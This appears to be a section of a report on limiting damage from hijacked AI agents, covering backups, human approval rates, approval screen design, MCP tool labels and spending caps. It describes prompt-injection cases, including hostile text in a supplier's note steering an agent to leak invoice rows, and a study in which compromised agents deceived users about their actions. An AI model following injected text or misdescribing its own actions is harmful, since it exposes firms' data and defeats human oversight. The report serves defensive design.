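Data leaks are always irreversible, but a firm can often ensure in advance that damage will be reversible by keeping a good copy elsewhere. Many people haven't done this. Among the file-misuse reports in which the outcome was known, Zhong and colleagues classed 40% as partly or wholly unrecoverable, 29% as repairable with substantial effort, and 31% as easy to repair.

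A backup has to be out of the agent's reach. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the data and the means of recovering it were both within reach. Git, which programmers use to keep past versions of their code, has a similar weakness because it stores those versions in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. The firm should therefore keep its copy of the contracts under a login that the assistant doesn't have.

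Restoring a backup can also destroy work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, had someone else edit another paragraph, and then restored the earlier version. This removed both edits in all four files they tried. A method that merged the versions kept the later work, but when both edits touched the same line, a person had to decide what to keep. Four small files are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a firm that restores its contracts folder a week after an attack needs to check what employees have added since.

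Few studies of agents address recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Firms usually ask a person to approve changes they can't make reversible. Meta's rule also relies on human approval when an agent has all three properties. Measurements from 2026 suggest that people are poor at judging these requests under ordinary conditions.

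Users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

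Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose than real users, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% fits the loss of attention that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully because plans are rarer and describe the whole job. Some users must also reject harmless plans because they prefer another approach.

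Fewer approval requests might help people concentrate, and McKerchar recommends approving safe, frequent actions automatically and reserving human approval for rare, irreversible ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with its models. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that only a tiny fraction of the actions were irreversible.

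It is hard to choose which actions an agent should ask about before taking them. In Waghmare and Sufi's replays, a rule that paused only high-severity actions covered just 9 of the 29 attack actions and would have interrupted ordinary runs an average of about 0.9 times each. The rule that covered all 29 would have interrupted them about 1.6 times each.

### What an approver needs to see

An agent's request can look harmless because the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hostile text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor, and the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

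Damage can build up in the same way. The accounts assistant might ask to move the contracts into a temporary folder, and an hour later ask to clear it. An employee could approve both requests without realising that the second destroys the contracts.

Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 volunteers for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

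| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

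Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests but took longer to decide. It is less certain that rearranging the same facts helps. After adjustment, the last two rows differed by an improvement of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point worsening. The volunteers' only task was to judge requests, and half of these were malicious, a far higher share than anyone meets at work. Even under the best conditions, they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

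Hossain and colleagues derive four requirements for the screen:

- It quotes the user's original restriction word for word.
- It shows the exact tool, item and recipient, taken from a record of the call and not from the agent's description, and software checks them again if they change after the review.
- It states in one sentence what the action will do in combination with earlier steps.
- It links that sentence to the evidence, and marks missing evidence as missing.

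The second requirement matters most after a hijack, because a hijacked agent may also misdescribe what it is doing. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) put 303 people through scenarios in which a compromised agent deceived them, and only 8.6% noticed.

Showing reviewers a command is little better than showing them a description. Zhong and colleagues point out that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. OpenAI likewise wants reviewers to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For the accounts assistant, a useful screen might show that the call will delete 214 signed contracts, that no other copy exists, and that the employee asked only for invoices to be paid. The number of files and the existence of a backup would matter little in judging a leak, but they determine how much the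 employee risks by approving a deletion.

A control that rejects an action also has to stop it. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection but still let the agent proceed. A firm can test its control by rejecting a harmless deletion and checking that the file is still there.

### Labels that tools give themselves

Software can ask about the right calls only if it has information about what each tool does. Tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can carry labels for this purpose. A post on the official MCP blog (2026) describes four, all called hints. One marks a tool as read-only. Another indicates whether a tool that makes changes may destroy something or only adds to what is there. The other two cover whether repeating a call is safe and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If a supplier omits the labels,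 the standard's default for each is the worst case.

An application might skip confirmation for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. If a user asks an agent to clean up old files, the application can list them before the delete tool runs. But an agent can also do damage without destroying anything. A payment and a false recall notice both add something, so a supplier could honestly label the tools for them as non-destructive. An application that asked for confirmation only before running destructive tools would let both through.

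The labels are also unreliable when the firm has no reason to trust the supplier, because the supplier provides both the label and the tool. A dishonest supplier can label a tool as read-only even if it deletes the user's files. The standard therefore requires applications to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. In practice, most applications treat the user's decision to install a tool as enough evidence that it can be trusted.

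Honest labels can still be too coarse. Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints for 481 tools with their own draft classes and found that the two differed for 118 tools. For 20 tools, the hints implied that no approval was needed, but the draft classes required it. The comparison doesn't show which was right. One of the two authors later reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, and only 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft.

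The blog post recommends using labels to decide when to ask the user, and relying on network controls or sandboxes for guarantees. For the contracts folder, a file store that rejects the assistant's delete calls, however the tool is labeled, would provide the equivalent guarantee.

### What a spending cap can and cannot bound

With a cap on payments, a firm can calculate its possible loss without predicting what an employee will notice. Suppose an agent goes through 1,000 runs in which it reads an attacker's text, that 1% of those runs end in a hijack, and that software outside the agent limits spending to $50 per run. The average loss is then at most:

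1,000 × 0.01 × $50 = $500

The 1% rate is only an illustration. In tests Anthropic commissioned, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against its latest models without extra safeguards, and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access to the computer. At those rates, the average loss would be up to $45 and $9,515, respectively. The tests used attacks that weren't tailored to these models, so a determined attacker might do better.

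The loss on a single day could be much higher than the average. If an email that hijacks the assistant once does so every time, all 1,000 runs could fail together, for a loss of $50,000. A second cap on total spending per day would limit that loss.

Now suppose the agent can also delete the only copy of the contracts folder. The first successful hijack destroys everything, so what matters is the chance that at least one of the 1,000 attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, that chance is:

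1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 99.996%

At the 0.09% rate it is still about 59%. If losing the contracts would cost the firm $200,000, the expected loss is almost $200,000 at the higher rate and about $119,000 at the lower one. The $50 cap makes no difference, because deleting files spends no money. A limit of one deletion per run doesn't help either if a single call can delete the whole folder. If each run could delete only one file, ten hijacked runs would destroy ten files, and the attacker could choose the most valuable ones.

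A firm can restore the folder from a backup that the assistant can't reach. If each restoration takes $50 worth of an employee's time, ten hijacks cost about $500, plus the value of any work added since the last backup.
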